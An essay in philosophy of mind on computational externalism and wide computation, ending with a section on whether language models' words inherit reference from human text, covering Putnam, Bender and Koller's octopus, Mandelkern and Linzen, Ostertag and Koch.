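Oron Shagrir devised an electrical system with two gates, *a* and *b*. Both gates receive the same two inputs, each of which is low (0 to 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). The order of the inputs makes no difference. The last two columns show the voltages as 0s and 1s, first counting every voltage above 2.5 as 1, and then only those above 5.

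| Inputs | Output of *a* | Output of *b* | Threshold at 2.5 volts | Threshold at 5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0, 0 gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 0, 0 gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0 |
| low, medium | medium | medium | 0, 1 gives *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 0, 0 gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0 |
| low, high | medium | high | 0, 1 gives *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 0, 1 gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | medium | 1, 1 gives *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 0, 0 gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0 |
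| medium, high | medium | high | 1, 1 gives *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 0, 1 gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1 |
| high, high | high | medium | 1, 1 gives *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1, 1 gives *a* = 1, *b* = 0 |

With the threshold at 2.5 volts, both gates output 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so both compute OR. With the threshold at 5 volts, gate *a* outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Gate *b* outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1, so it computes "exclusive or" (XOR).

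The first three columns contain all the relevant physics, but they don't determine where to put the threshold. Chalmers's requirement that the rules hold counterfactually, which ruled out the rock, doesn't determine it either, because both ways of grouping the voltages give rules that hold for every input the device could receive.

Even a gate with only two voltages can be interpreted as computing different functions. Suppose it outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts counts as 1, but OR if 5 volts counts as 0. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish this uncertainty about what the voltages stand for from the three-voltage case, where we don't know which voltages to group together. A slide rule's use also depends on what its physical states stand for. Sliding one scale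 along the other adds two lengths, but people can use it to multiply because the numbers are spaced logarithmically.

### Whether the device computes all of them

An internalist can say that the device computes OR, AND and XOR all at once. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement more than one computation and isn't alarmed by it. Harbecke and Shagrir, in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, give three objections to this reply:

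- We don't talk this way. We say that a supermarket cashier is adding, not that the cashier is also subtracting.
- Hardly any two complex systems would be computationally equivalent. If a replica of your brain had a single neuron with three stable states instead of two, it would implement some automata that your brain doesn't.
- Too many things would compute. A tap with two inlets would compute OR, since water comes out if it comes in through either.

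None of these arguments is decisive. Chalmers already holds that everything implements some simple computation, so he can accept that the tap does too. Two brains can share the automaton we care about without sharing all the others. We may call the cashier's activity addition because addition explains why the customer pays the right amount, but that doesn't show that the cashier implements no other automaton.

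Other internalists look for a single description that avoids the choice. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, according to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, identify the device's computation with its basic structure, which is the table with all three kinds of state kept apart. Under a similar rule from Tucker, two voltages count as different only if the system's outputs are sensitive to the difference. For the two-voltage gate, this approach gives a description less specific than either AND or OR. It specifies that one kind of output occurs only when both inputs are of that kind, but not which kind means "true". The drawback is that scientists often want to explain behaviour by saying that something computes AND, which this view excludes from the computational description.

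Accepting every automaton, together with Chalmers's sufficiency thesis, also has the strange consequence that one system might have two minds. If a system can run several simple automata at once, perhaps it could run two very complex ones, each of which is enough for a mind. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, argues that the available theories of implementation don't rule out such a system under our laws of nature.

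In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds*, Shagrir argues that this result undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical, because one physical system would have two different minds. A defender of supervenience could answer that any exact copy of the system would also have both minds, so no two systems would differ mentally without differing physically. Nobody has found a second way of grouping the states of an actual brain that yields a second mind, but Shagrir's argument requires only that such a grouping be possible.

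### How far out the deciding facts lie

Harbecke and Shagrir think that the device implements all the automata but normally computes only one, and that the context determines which. Other philosophers agree that something outside the device is relevant but disagree about how far away it can be.

To identify which computation a system performs, Gualtiero Piccinini considers nothing beyond its input and output transducers, such as keyboards and screens or, in animals, sensory receptors and muscle fibres. For example, if gate *a* controls a robot arm that moves only when the gate's output is high, then medium and low outputs both leave the arm still, and we have a reason to say that the gate computes AND.

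Harbecke and Shagrir reply with the example of a marshaller who signals to aircraft. He raises both arms when he hears a beep in both ears, and one arm when he hears a beep in only one. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only if both his arms are up, which requires two beeps, so he computes AND. On an aircraft carrier, his ears and arms work in exactly the same way, but one raised arm means that a helicopter's wheel isn't properly out. Helicopter pilots lift off again if at least one arm is up, so he computes OR.

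An internalist could say that the difference lies in the pilots rather than the marshaller. The marshaller does the same thing in both jobs and might not know which kind of aircraft he is signalling to. The airport pilot treats one raised arm as no signal, while the helicopter pilot treats it as a reason to lift off, so the two pilots compute different functions of the same signals. The example supports Harbecke and Shagrir only if what other people do with someone's output helps determine what that person computes, which is the claim in dispute.

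Their other example is a retina that surgeons transplant into a heat detector. It receives the same light as before and gives off the same electrical signals and heat, but the detector uses only the heat. They think the retina no longer computes anything, just as a pipe doesn't compute by carrying water. But an internalist can answer that the retina still computes what it did before and that nothing uses the result.

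Nir Fresco, and later Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, appeal to factors beyond the transducers, but not to content. They imagine plankton with two light receptors. The plankton drift if both receptors are in darkness, swim upward if both receive bright light, and otherwise move sideways. If this behaviour benefits them by taking them to food near the surface, the important difference is between swimming upward and doing anything else, so their visual system computes AND. If it benefits them by taking them away from competitors, the important difference is between drifting and moving, so the system computes OR.

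On this view, a system's function determines what it computes, and a thing can have a function without representing anything. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood but doesn't represent blood. Shagrir instead appeals to what the system's states represent. How much this differs from the appeal to functions depends on one's theory of content, since teleosemanticists such as Millikan derive content from functions.

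### Burge and Egan on Marr's theory of vision

David Marr's theory of vision, which he published in the early 1980s, became the main test case for whether scientists identify computations by their surroundings. Marr wanted to explain how the visual system works out the shapes of things from the light that reaches the eye. He held that the retina computes this function:

∇²G ∗ I(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point of the image. G is a Gaussian function, which blurs the image slightly to remove noise. The Laplacian, ∇², is a kind of second derivative. The result crosses zero wherever the image suddenly gets lighter or darker, and in our world this often happens at the boundary of an object.

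Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory identifies perceptual states partly by what normally causes them. A state that represents the edges of objects in our world might represent shadows in a world where light behaved differently. If Marr's theory would count these as different perceptual states even though perceivers in the two worlds could be internally identical, it isn't individualistic.

Egan (1992) replied in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* that Burge had mistaken an informal presentation of the theory for the theory itself. Marr said that, from an information-processing point of view, the formula adequately describes what the retina does, and the formula doesn't mention objects. He called some of the elements that the visual system constructs "edges" and "bars", but warned that individually they don't reliably correspond to physical things such as object boundaries.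 Later processes group them by position, length, width and orientation.

Marr also thought that vision relies on assumptions about the world, which seems to support Burge. One, due to Shimon Ullman, is that any moving pattern that could be the image of a rigid body is the image of one. Ullman proved that three views of four points that don't all lie in one plane are enough to determine a rigid body's three-dimensional structure. But Egan pointed out that a mechanism "assumes" rigidity only in the sense that it gets shapes right when things are rigid. The same mechanism could exist in a world of soft, wobbling objects, although animals that relied on it probably wouldn't survive long.

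Egan agreed with Burge that the contents scientists give to visual states are usually broad, but she denied that computational theories use these contents to identify the states. An internalist about computation therefore doesn't need to find any narrow content, though most people on both sides had thought this necessary.

She also argued that physical duplicates must be computational duplicates, because any mapping from physical states to symbols that works for one works for the other. The three-voltage device shows a gap in this argument. The same mappings work for two copies of the device, but a computational externalist can say that the copies' surroundings make a different mapping correct for each.

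Harbecke and Shagrir think that Marr's theory supports them. Sudden changes of light in a scene are zero-crossings of a second derivative, and the visual system computes second derivatives. This mathematical match explains why it is useful for the system to compute them and not, say, to multiply. Egan can agree with all of this, because why a computation is useful is a different question from what makes it the one the system performs.

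### Content as a gloss

Egan has extended this view to mental representation in general in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She explains in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a complete computational theory specifies the mathematical function, the algorithm, the structures and processes involved, and how neurons realise them. It also has what she calls an ecological component, which includes facts about which things in the environment normally go with which inner states. On her view, saying that a state represents an edge adds only a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose, such as letting us call the state mistaken when something other than an edge causes it.

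In reply to a reader, Egan applied this to the frog that snaps at flies. A scientist may say that the frog's inner state means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, depending on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how it catches prey. Millikan and Neander disagreed about which of these contents the state has, but on Egan's view each can choose the content that suits their explanation.

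In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, written for an online symposium on the book, Shagrir argued that Egan can't treat the computation as real while treating content as a gloss. His example is a single gate connected to two pressure sensors on a robot's gripping surface. The gate's output is high if either input is high. In one set-up, high voltage means pressure, so the output reports pressure on the left *or* the right. In the other, low voltage means pressure. The output is low only if both inputs are low, so it reports pressure on the left *and* the right. OR explains the arm's movements in the first set-up, and AND explains them in the second.

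According to Shagrir, what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If he is right and content is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan, however, had written that computational structures are "as real as written texts, maps and so on".

Egan answered in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's response to any given voltage is an internal fact. The relevant external facts are about causes, such as which voltages reach the gate, and not about what represents what. She argued that once we have said how the gate behaves at each voltage, nothing about its computation remains indeterminate.

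Egan is right that we can explain the arm's movements by the wiring, without mentioning content. But the sensors and the arm are outside the gate. If their wiring determines whether the gate computes OR or AND, the gate's computation depends on its immediate surroundings, as Piccinini thinks. If instead the list of voltages is the whole computational description, the gate doesn't compute one function rather than the other, and the mathematical function is a gloss too.

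Egan might not mind the second option. In her precis, she says there is little point in asking whether inner structures *really* represent particular vectors, and that all attributions of content have a practical motive. The causal organization would still be real, but it is less clear that the mathematics would still belong to the theory. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, another contribution to the symposium, Mace and Roskies call her two commitments "uneasy bedfellows".

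### Monkeys that gained a new dimension of colour

Richmond, in *Computational Externalism*, complains that arguments for externalism tend to rely on toy examples. He distinguishes the dispute about how to classify a computation whose structure we already know from the dispute about whether surroundings help determine the structure itself. He counts only four earlier philosophers who clearly defended externalism about structure. His own argument for it uses the science of colour vision and doesn't appeal to representation.

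The human retina has three kinds of cone cell, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Circuits that receive the cones' signals compare them, for example by subtracting the M signal from the L signal. Our distant primate ancestors had only two kinds of cone, as male squirrel monkeys still do. In 2009, Mancuso and colleagues injected a virus carrying the gene for a third light-sensitive pigment into the retinas of adult male squirrel monkeys. As soon as enough cones were making the pigment, the monkeys had a new dimension of colour vision.

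Most researchers think this happened too fast for the monkeys to have grown new circuits. The old circuits began to perform new computations. On one hypothesis, cells that had all been computing M − S split into two groups, with one computing M − (S + L) and the other L − (S + M).

Richmond argues that internalists will struggle to say why this change to the cones altered the computation. The extra kind of cone can't be the whole explanation, because many women have four or five kinds and seem to perform the same computations as everyone else. An externalist can say that the monkeys could now respond to differences in the light around them that they couldn't before.

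An internalist could reply that the circuits perform the same subtraction as before, with inputs from different cells. On this view, the untreated monkeys already computed L − M, but M cones supplied both terms. Richmond knows of no scientist who describes two-cone vision this way, and the researchers who think the wiring stayed the same say that the computation changed. That is good evidence about how scientists use the word "computation", though an internalist could still prefer another use.

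The treated monkeys aren't physical duplicates of the untreated ones, because their cones differ. So the case doesn't show that duplicates can perform different computations, and Richmond doesn't claim that it does. He uses "externalism" to mean that facts about the environment help determine which computation a system performs. On the version he finds more plausible, every environment that interests cognitive scientists counts equally, wherever the animal is. Duplicates, including Adam and his twin, would then always perform the same computation. Richmond is more concerned with method. He concludes that a complete map of a brain's connections wouldn't reveal what the brain computes, and that the same is true of a neural network's nodes and weights.

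### Computing the wrong thing

Tucker's argument for internalism starts from the fact that machines can miscompute, which means computing something other than what they should. A machine with a flat battery doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing at all.

Suppose three machines of the same model are meant to output no more than 5 volts given a certain input. The first does so, the second outputs 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it outputs nothing. If a machine's purpose determined what it computes, all three would compute the same function. But the second seems to compute a different function, and the third none. Tucker concludes that a machine's inner workings determine what it actually computes, though its surroundings can determine what it should compute.

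This is a good objection to the view that purpose alone determines what a machine computes, which Tucker tentatively attributes to Piccinini. It doesn't work against Shagrir, because on his view the context only selects among automata that the system implements. Suppose a machine's context sets the threshold for gate *a* at 5 volts, so that the gate should compute AND, and a fault then makes it behave like gate *b*. With the same threshold, it now computes XOR, which is a miscomputation. Tucker concludes only that externalist accounts face difficulties that his own avoids, although his subtitle calls individualism "the only way to do it".

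### What remains of sufficiency

Computational externalism could be used to defend the claim that some computation guarantees a belief about water. If what a computation's states represent helps determine which computation it is, a computation about water differs from one about twater, however similar the twins' brains are. Adam and Twin Adam would then be running different computations, so their case would no longer be a counterexample to the claim.

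Rescorla argues that content helps to identify some computations. Chalmers replied that if we build representation into computation, the claim that computation suffices for representation is nearly trivial. In the same way, a mosquito bite guarantees that there was a mosquito, but only by definition. The claim wouldn't explain how a physical system comes to have thoughts about water. An engineer who copied Adam's causal organization exactly would still have to find out what the copy's states represented before knowing whether it ran Adam's computation.

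If surroundings instead decide only how to group a system's physical states, as with the three-voltage device, the twins probably run the same computation. Their receptors and muscles work alike, and the two liquids play the same part in their lives, so nothing about XYZ is a reason to use a different threshold. The argument against the claim about water then works for the twins, even if some other duplicates run different computations.

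The general claim that some computation guarantees a mind could also survive on this view, but a brain in unsuitable surroundings might fail to perform that computation. Defenders of sufficiency can avoid this by talking about implementation instead of computation, as Chalmers did from the start. Shagrir agrees that the device implements all its automata wherever it is, and says only that it doesn't *compute* them all. If a mind depended only on implementation, it wouldn't depend on its surroundings, but defenders would then have to accept that one brain might have two minds.

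## Computations that run partly outside the individual

Shagrir and his critics disagree about which computation a device performs, but they take for granted that it happens inside the device. Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, argued that some computations run partly in a person's surroundings. He was attacking an argument for internalism about psychology:

1. Psychology classifies mental states and processes only as computational states and processes.
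2. An individual's computational states and processes supervene on the individual's inner physical state.
3. So psychology classifies only states and processes that supervene on the individual's inner physical state.

Wilson rejected only the second premise, arguing that the system that does the computing may be larger than the individual. He called a computational system wide if no individual contains all of it. He allowed that many computations are not wide, and that much of the processing in a wide system may still happen in someone's head.

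### Multiplying on paper

Wilson's simplest example is long multiplication. Suppose Adam multiplies 47 by 36 in the way most schools teach.

| Step | In Adam's head | On the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 | He recalls 42 and keeps the 4 to carry | He writes 2 |
| 4 × 6 | He recalls 24 and adds the 4 | He writes 28 in front of the 2, making 282 |
| 47 × 30 | He shifts one place left and repeats the procedure with the 3 | He writes 1410 under 282 |
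| Addition | He adds one column at a time | He writes 1692 |

Adam has the rules in his head, including the times table, how to carry and where to write, but most of the symbols are on the paper. He can forget 282 while he works on the second row, as long as he remembers where to look for it. In Wilson's terms, his head stores a pointer to the symbol rather than the symbol itself.

Chalmers's account of implementation fits this case easily. In a combinatorial-state automaton for this system, some values describe Adam and others give the digit in each place on the paper. The rules also hold counterfactually, since Adam would have written 8 first if the top number had been 48. The definition doesn't require all the parts to be inside one individual, and Wilson says that wide systems implement programs in the same way desktop computers do.

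Now suppose someone changes 282 to 292 while Adam is busy with the second row. He doesn't notice, so his inner state is the same as it would have been without the change. But the system made up of Adam and the paper is in a different state, and will arrive at 1702. The state of the wide computation therefore doesn't supervene on Adam's inner state.

An internalist can reply that Adam also runs a computation of his own, which takes in digits and produces hand movements. Wilson can agree, but that computation handles only a few digits at a time, and it takes Adam and the paper together to multiply 47 by 36 and get 1692. Kersten's *Wide Computation* (2020) describes a similar proposal by A. J. Wells about Turing machines, which consist of a controller with finitely many states and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Cognitive scientists have usually put both in the head, but Wells puts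 the controller in the brain and the tape in the environment.

### Scenes and landscapes

Wilson also wanted examples from psychology. One is a theory of how people see shapes, which grew out of work by Campbell and Robson in 1968. On this theory, different sets of neurons respond to different gratings, which are patterns of stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The brightness of a grating at a point (x, y) is:

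L(x, y) = L₀[1 + c sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)]

L₀ is the average brightness. The theory uses the other four numbers: the contrast c between light and dark, the spatial frequency f (how tightly packed the stripes are), the orientation θ, and the phase φ, which says where the stripes begin. The theory's boldest claim is that any natural scene breaks down into gratings. A formal description of the environment is then a list of gratings, with these numbers for each. Psychologists can measure how much contrast a person needs to see stripes of each frequency, much as they can measure how much contrast a lens passes from an object to its image. Wilson concluded that the system they study begins in the scene and not at the eye.

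His other example is C. R. Gallistel's theory of how ants and bees find their way home. By dead reckoning, an animal works out its position from its own movements:

position at time T = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

Here v is the ant's velocity, and the nest is at zero. To get v, the ant needs its speed, its heading relative to the sun, and the sun's compass direction, which it works out from a sighting of the sun and an internal clock. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 10 metres at noon, when the sun is due south, and another 10 metres later, when the sun is due west, keeping the sun on its right both times. It has gone east and then south, so its nest is about 14 metres to the northwest. The formal description of the environment's part would give the sun's direction at each time and the ant's actual path over the ground.

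These examples are weaker than the multiplication one. Gallistel describes a close match between the geometry of the ant's journey and the operations in its brain. But a match does not show that the journey is part of the computation, since a forecast can match the weather even though the weather is not part of the computation that produces it. Wilson saw that an internalist could read both theories as being about the image on the retina and the map in the ant's brain. Gallistel said that he wanted to understand learning as something neurons do.

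Wilson answered that the ant must sometimes correct its map by checking its position against things around it. A wide theory can describe these exchanges with the environment in the same computational terms as the steps in the brain. An internalist has to explain them in some other way, but can simply treat them as inputs, like typing on a keyboard.

Losonsky (1995), in *Embedded Systems vs. Individualism*, argued that the environment does more than trigger computations and supply their input. He drew on computational models of infant development and of artificial agents. When an infant reaches for something, each movement changes what the infant sees, and this guides the next movement. Losonsky thought we should analyse grasping as a sequence of steps that involve structures both inside and outside the infant. This is more like Adam's case than the ant's, because Adam changes the paper and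 his later steps depend on what he wrote, while the ant's calculations have no effect on the sun.

### Whether the skin is a boundary

Egan argued that physical duplicates must be computational duplicates, which would make computational descriptions internalist by nature. Wilson replied that this supports internalism only if the individual is the whole computing system. If the system is Adam and his paper, Egan's argument implies only that a duplicate of both would run the same computation, not that a duplicate of Adam with a different sheet in front of him would.

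Egan's later paper makes it harder for her to insist on the skin as a boundary, because she wrote there that the line between organism and environment is of no particular interest to computational psychology. She was arguing that small components, such as the visex, should be classified without regard to the rest of the organism. But if the line doesn't matter for classification, it gives no reason to deny that some components are outside the organism.

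Gabriel Segal, whom Wilson quotes, seems to have accepted that wide computations are possible but denied that there are any. He called the whole subject "the largest integrated system available". Whether he was right depends on what "integrated" means. Adam and his paper are integrated while he multiplies if parts only have to work together to produce a result, but not if they have to stay together from one task to the next, as the parts of a brain do.

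A different objection is that the best computational theories are about modules, mental systems that do one kind of job with a limited stock of information. If modules work in relative isolation even from the rest of the mind, they may seem unlikely to extend into the world. Wilson answered that a module's limited stock of information could be outside the head.

In a 1997 review, Segal suggested that someone could accept wide computations and still deny that they are wide *thinking*. The marks on Adam's paper stand for numbers only because people use them that way, but his thoughts don't seem to get their meaning from anyone's use of them. In *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism*, Kersten (2016) replied that we need non-semantic properties to identify computations in any case. This is a good defence of the claim that Adam's paper is part of a computation, but it doesn't show that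 the paper is part of his mind.

### Kersten's criterion

Kersten thought that Wilson's account of implementation let in too much, since the weather and breathing also have states that lead to one another in regular ways. It also couldn't explain how a wide system might compute the wrong thing. He adopted Piccinini's account instead, on which a system computes if it meets three conditions:

- Its parts form an organized mechanism with a function.
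- The mechanism computes at least one mathematical function, taking inputs to outputs.
- It does so by manipulating medium-independent vehicles, meaning that the process responds to some pattern in them and not to what they are made of.

The system is wide if parts of its mechanism lie outside the individual. Adam and his paper meet all three conditions, and it makes no difference whether he writes in pencil or chalk. Digestion fails the last condition, because a stomach has to break down actual food.

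Kersten's own examples are a blind person exploring a space with a cane and a bat locating objects by sound. The bat judges an object's height using folds in its ear, which filter the echo before the brain processes it. But the ear is part of the bat, so the system is wide only if it also includes the sound outside. There is a better case for including the sound than the ant's sun, because the echo depends on a call the bat makes.

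In his later work, Kersten considered the objection that it is simpler to describe all this as computation inside an animal that depends heavily on its surroundings. The same events occur on either description, the objection goes, so there is no need to add systems that are part animal and part environment. He answered that a computational explanation has to say which mechanism is responsible, and that experiments can help to identify it. Following Carl Craver, he counts something as part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes it.

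He applied this test to female crickets, which find mates by following the male's song. A tube connecting the female's ears helps filter out sounds outside a range of about 4 to 5 kilohertz. Kersten suggested altering the frequency of the song, or the length of the tube, to see how each affects her ability to find the male. However, the tube is inside the cricket, and altering the song would affect her even if it were only an input. Interfering with her search also seems unlikely to change the song, though it would change the sound that reaches her ears. Adam's paper does better on this test, because changing a digit changes his answer, and giving him a different problem changes the digits he writes.

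Baumgartner and Wilutzky objected that such experiments can't distinguish a mechanism's parts from things that merely affect it. Kersten replied that the requirement of medium-independent vehicles narrows the candidates. It does, but text that someone types into a computer is also medium-independent, and it is an input rather than a part. A better reason for counting Adam's paper as a part is that it stores intermediate results until the calculation uses them, as a computer's memory does.

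### Where a computation is and which one it is

Kersten distinguishes the question of where a computation's parts are from the question of what makes it the computation it is. The two are independent, so there are four possible combinations:

| | **Only the system's own organization decides which computation it performs** | **Things outside the system help decide** |
|---|---|---|
| **All the parts are inside the individual** | Adam's brain, on Chalmers's account | Adam's brain, if his surroundings decide how to group its states |
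| **Some parts are outside** | Adam and his paper, on Chalmers's account | Adam and his paper, if other people's use of the answer decides how to group their states |

Wilson moved from one question to the other when he said that we can't classify all the states of a wide system individualistically. That is true if it means that Adam's inner state isn't enough to classify them. But the state of Adam and the paper together might be enough, without anything beyond them.

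Content externalism is a third claim, because a thought could be about something outside Adam even if the whole computation were in his brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* contrasts content externalism with externalism about vehicles, better known as the extended mind thesis. Wilson later described wide computationalism as a forerunner of that thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers named in 1998.

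### What a wide computation could guarantee

If a computation can include some of a thinker's surroundings, perhaps it can also fix some of the content that depends on them. Burge's patient Alf is a promising case. Doctors use "arthritis" differently in the two communities Burge describes, so the people around Alf differ in their causal organization. The computation in Alf's brain is the same in both communities, but a computation that he and the other speakers implemented together could differ.

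Water is a harder case, because widening the system doesn't by itself produce a computation that guarantees a belief about water. Suppose we enlarge Adam's system to include his taps and lakes. Twin Adam's enlarged system has XYZ in the same places, and XYZ behaves just as water does in everyday conditions. If the formal description covers only this everyday behaviour, the two systems run the same computation. A more detailed description could distinguish the liquids by how they react in a laboratory, but a system containing no water could still implement that computation if its parts interacted in the same pattern.

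Widening the system also changes what the claim of sufficiency says. The specific claim was that some computation C guarantees that whatever implements it believes that p. If Alf and his community implement C together, this would mean that the community fears it has arthritis in its thigh. The claim has to become:

∃C □∀x (I(x, C) → ∃y (P(y, x) ∧ B(y, p)))

P(y, x) means that y is the part of x that plays Alf's role. The computation would then guarantee that someone has the belief, but the believer would be only part of the system that implements the computation, so an engineer who wanted to give a machine Alf's belief this way would also have to supply the doctors.

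In some wide systems it isn't clear that any part has the relevant belief. Edwin Hutchins studied the teams that navigate large ships, whose members take different measurements and combine them using charts and instruments. As Kersten explains, Hutchins treated the whole team as the system that computes the ship's position. Even if that computation guarantees a correct answer, it may not guarantee that any one sailor knows where the ship is.

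## Whether a language model's words inherit their reference from human text

Alf can worry about arthritis partly because other people use the word "arthritis". A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends on words written by people for nearly everything it does. It has had no direct contact with water or with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but it produces fluent sentences about both. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the words in those sentences refer to anything.

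Words can refer even if a machine with no mind printed them, as in a newspaper. So someone who denies that models have beliefs can still hold that their words refer. Koch defends this combination in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. He considers only semantic reference, which is what a word itself refers to, and not what a speaker means to refer to by using it. Whether a model's words refer matters for fact-checking. If a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", we want to call the sentence false, but Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that we couldn't if the model's "Peano" referred to nobody.

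Developers train a language model by making it predict text. The model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding tokens. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of "bank", which needs different numbers in a passage about rivers than in one about money. The model uses the adjusted lists to compute a probability for each token that might come next. These calculations depend on the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that start out random. The training program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good answers. Otherwise, as Koch notes, it might follow "What is the capital of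 France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Finally, they adjust it using people's ratings of its answers.

### The octopus on the cable

Putnam discussed a machine like this in *Reason, Truth and History*, decades before anyone could build one. It could pass for a person in typed conversation, but it had no sense organs and no way to act on anything. It could chat about apples but wouldn't recognise one. Two of these machines talking to each other would carry on in the same way even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their word "apple" doesn't refer to apples, just as an ant's track in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill doesn't depict him. He noted that the machine is causally connected to apples through programmers who had seen them, but he thought this connection was much too weak for the word to refer to them.

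Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) contains the best-known version of this doubt. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and message each other by underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

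The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. Bender and Koller conclude that it didn't learn what the words mean, and that A herself supplied whatever meaning she found in its earlier replies.

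They took meaning to be the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and argued that nothing could learn this relation from the expressions alone. They also tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models give sensible advice about sticks and bears, so the octopus, which also had far less text to learn from, is a poor guide to what a system can do after training on text. But giving useful advice doesn't show that their words refer to anything. Putnam's machine conversed as well as a person, and he still denied that it referred to apples.

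### Luke's message about Peano

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied to the sceptics in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), drawing on Kripke and on Putnam's own earlier work. They describe two ways you might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, wandering ants happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, your friend Luke texts it to you. Luke knows of Peano only from an article that consisted of this one sentence, which is false because it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness.

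Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet Luke has never met Peano, and his only belief about him is false. He has a word that other people used for Peano, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. So a speaker can refer to something without contact with it or knowledge of it, and a model's lack of both doesn't show that its words fail to refer. The words in its training text have the same kind of history as the one Luke read.

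This removes an objection, but it doesn't show that a model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen concluded only that the words' histories *may* be enough, and they thought much depends on whether models belong to our speech community. Luke differs from the ants in more than the history of his words. He also speaks English and meant to tell you something. If either is necessary for reference, the comparison with Luke is no evidence that a model's words refer.

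### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not in general explain what the word refers to. He uses the name "naive externalism" for the view that history is enough. His objection relies on the idea that to ask why something happened is to ask why it happened instead of something else. Suppose John gets paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only about one in ten of them. His untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis when José, who never had syphilis, didn't, but it doesn't explain why he got it when another untreated patient didn't.

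The history of the word "water" gives a good explanation of why it refers to H₂O on Earth and not to XYZ, since people on Earth have used it around H₂O and never around XYZ. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Oxygen was present wherever H₂O was, so the word's history connects it to both.

Appealing to experts doesn't help much to explain why "water" refers to H₂O. We might defer to chemists, who use the word only for pure samples of H₂O, but chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which isn't pure. We could count only what they say while doing science, but Ostertag points out that their usage varies even there. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes may mean something more specific. We would also have to explain how everyone else defers to exactly the right uses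 by the right people, and a naive externalist can explain this only by the word's history.

This is a good argument against naive externalism as a complete theory of reference. Kripke's baptism faces the same problem, since the horse was also a mammal and a grey thing. But the problem arises for people as much as for models. Whatever makes the human word "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen had already done so before any model processed the word. A defender of inheritance therefore has to explain only how the reference gets from the training text to the model's output. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents this if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, though he doubts both.

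### Training in place of an intention

Kripke wanted speakers to intend to keep a name's reference because someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Koch argues that this intention matters only because it ensures continuity between earlier and later uses of a word, and that something else could also ensure it. On Koch's account, training does this for a language model by pushing it towards using each word as people used it in the training texts, so the model's "Napoleon" still refers to the emperor even if the model can't intend anything.

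Koch extends this to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is relevantly like certain samples. They include "water" and "tiger", as well as social words such as "money". On this account, a model needs no sample of water to refer to it, just as a child who learns "tiger" from a story needs no tiger to point at. It is enough that somebody once had the samples and that the word was passed down from them.

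Koch also adapts Gareth Evans's rival theory, on which a name refers to the main source of the information that people associate with it. Evans took this information to be beliefs, which Koch replaces with the statistics a model learns in training about which words occur near the name. The writers of the training text got their information about Napoleon mostly from Napoleon, through other people, so the model's "Napoleon" refers to him on this theory too.

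Koch's claim that developers have built models so that cases like the aardvark can't occur is too strong. If you tell a chatbot that your aardvark is called Napoleon, it will use the name for the aardvark for the rest of the conversation. This is only a small problem for his view, since the chatbot is following your use of the name, and he allows that a model can take up a name from a user within a chat. But it means training alone doesn't settle which earlier uses of a word the model's output continues.

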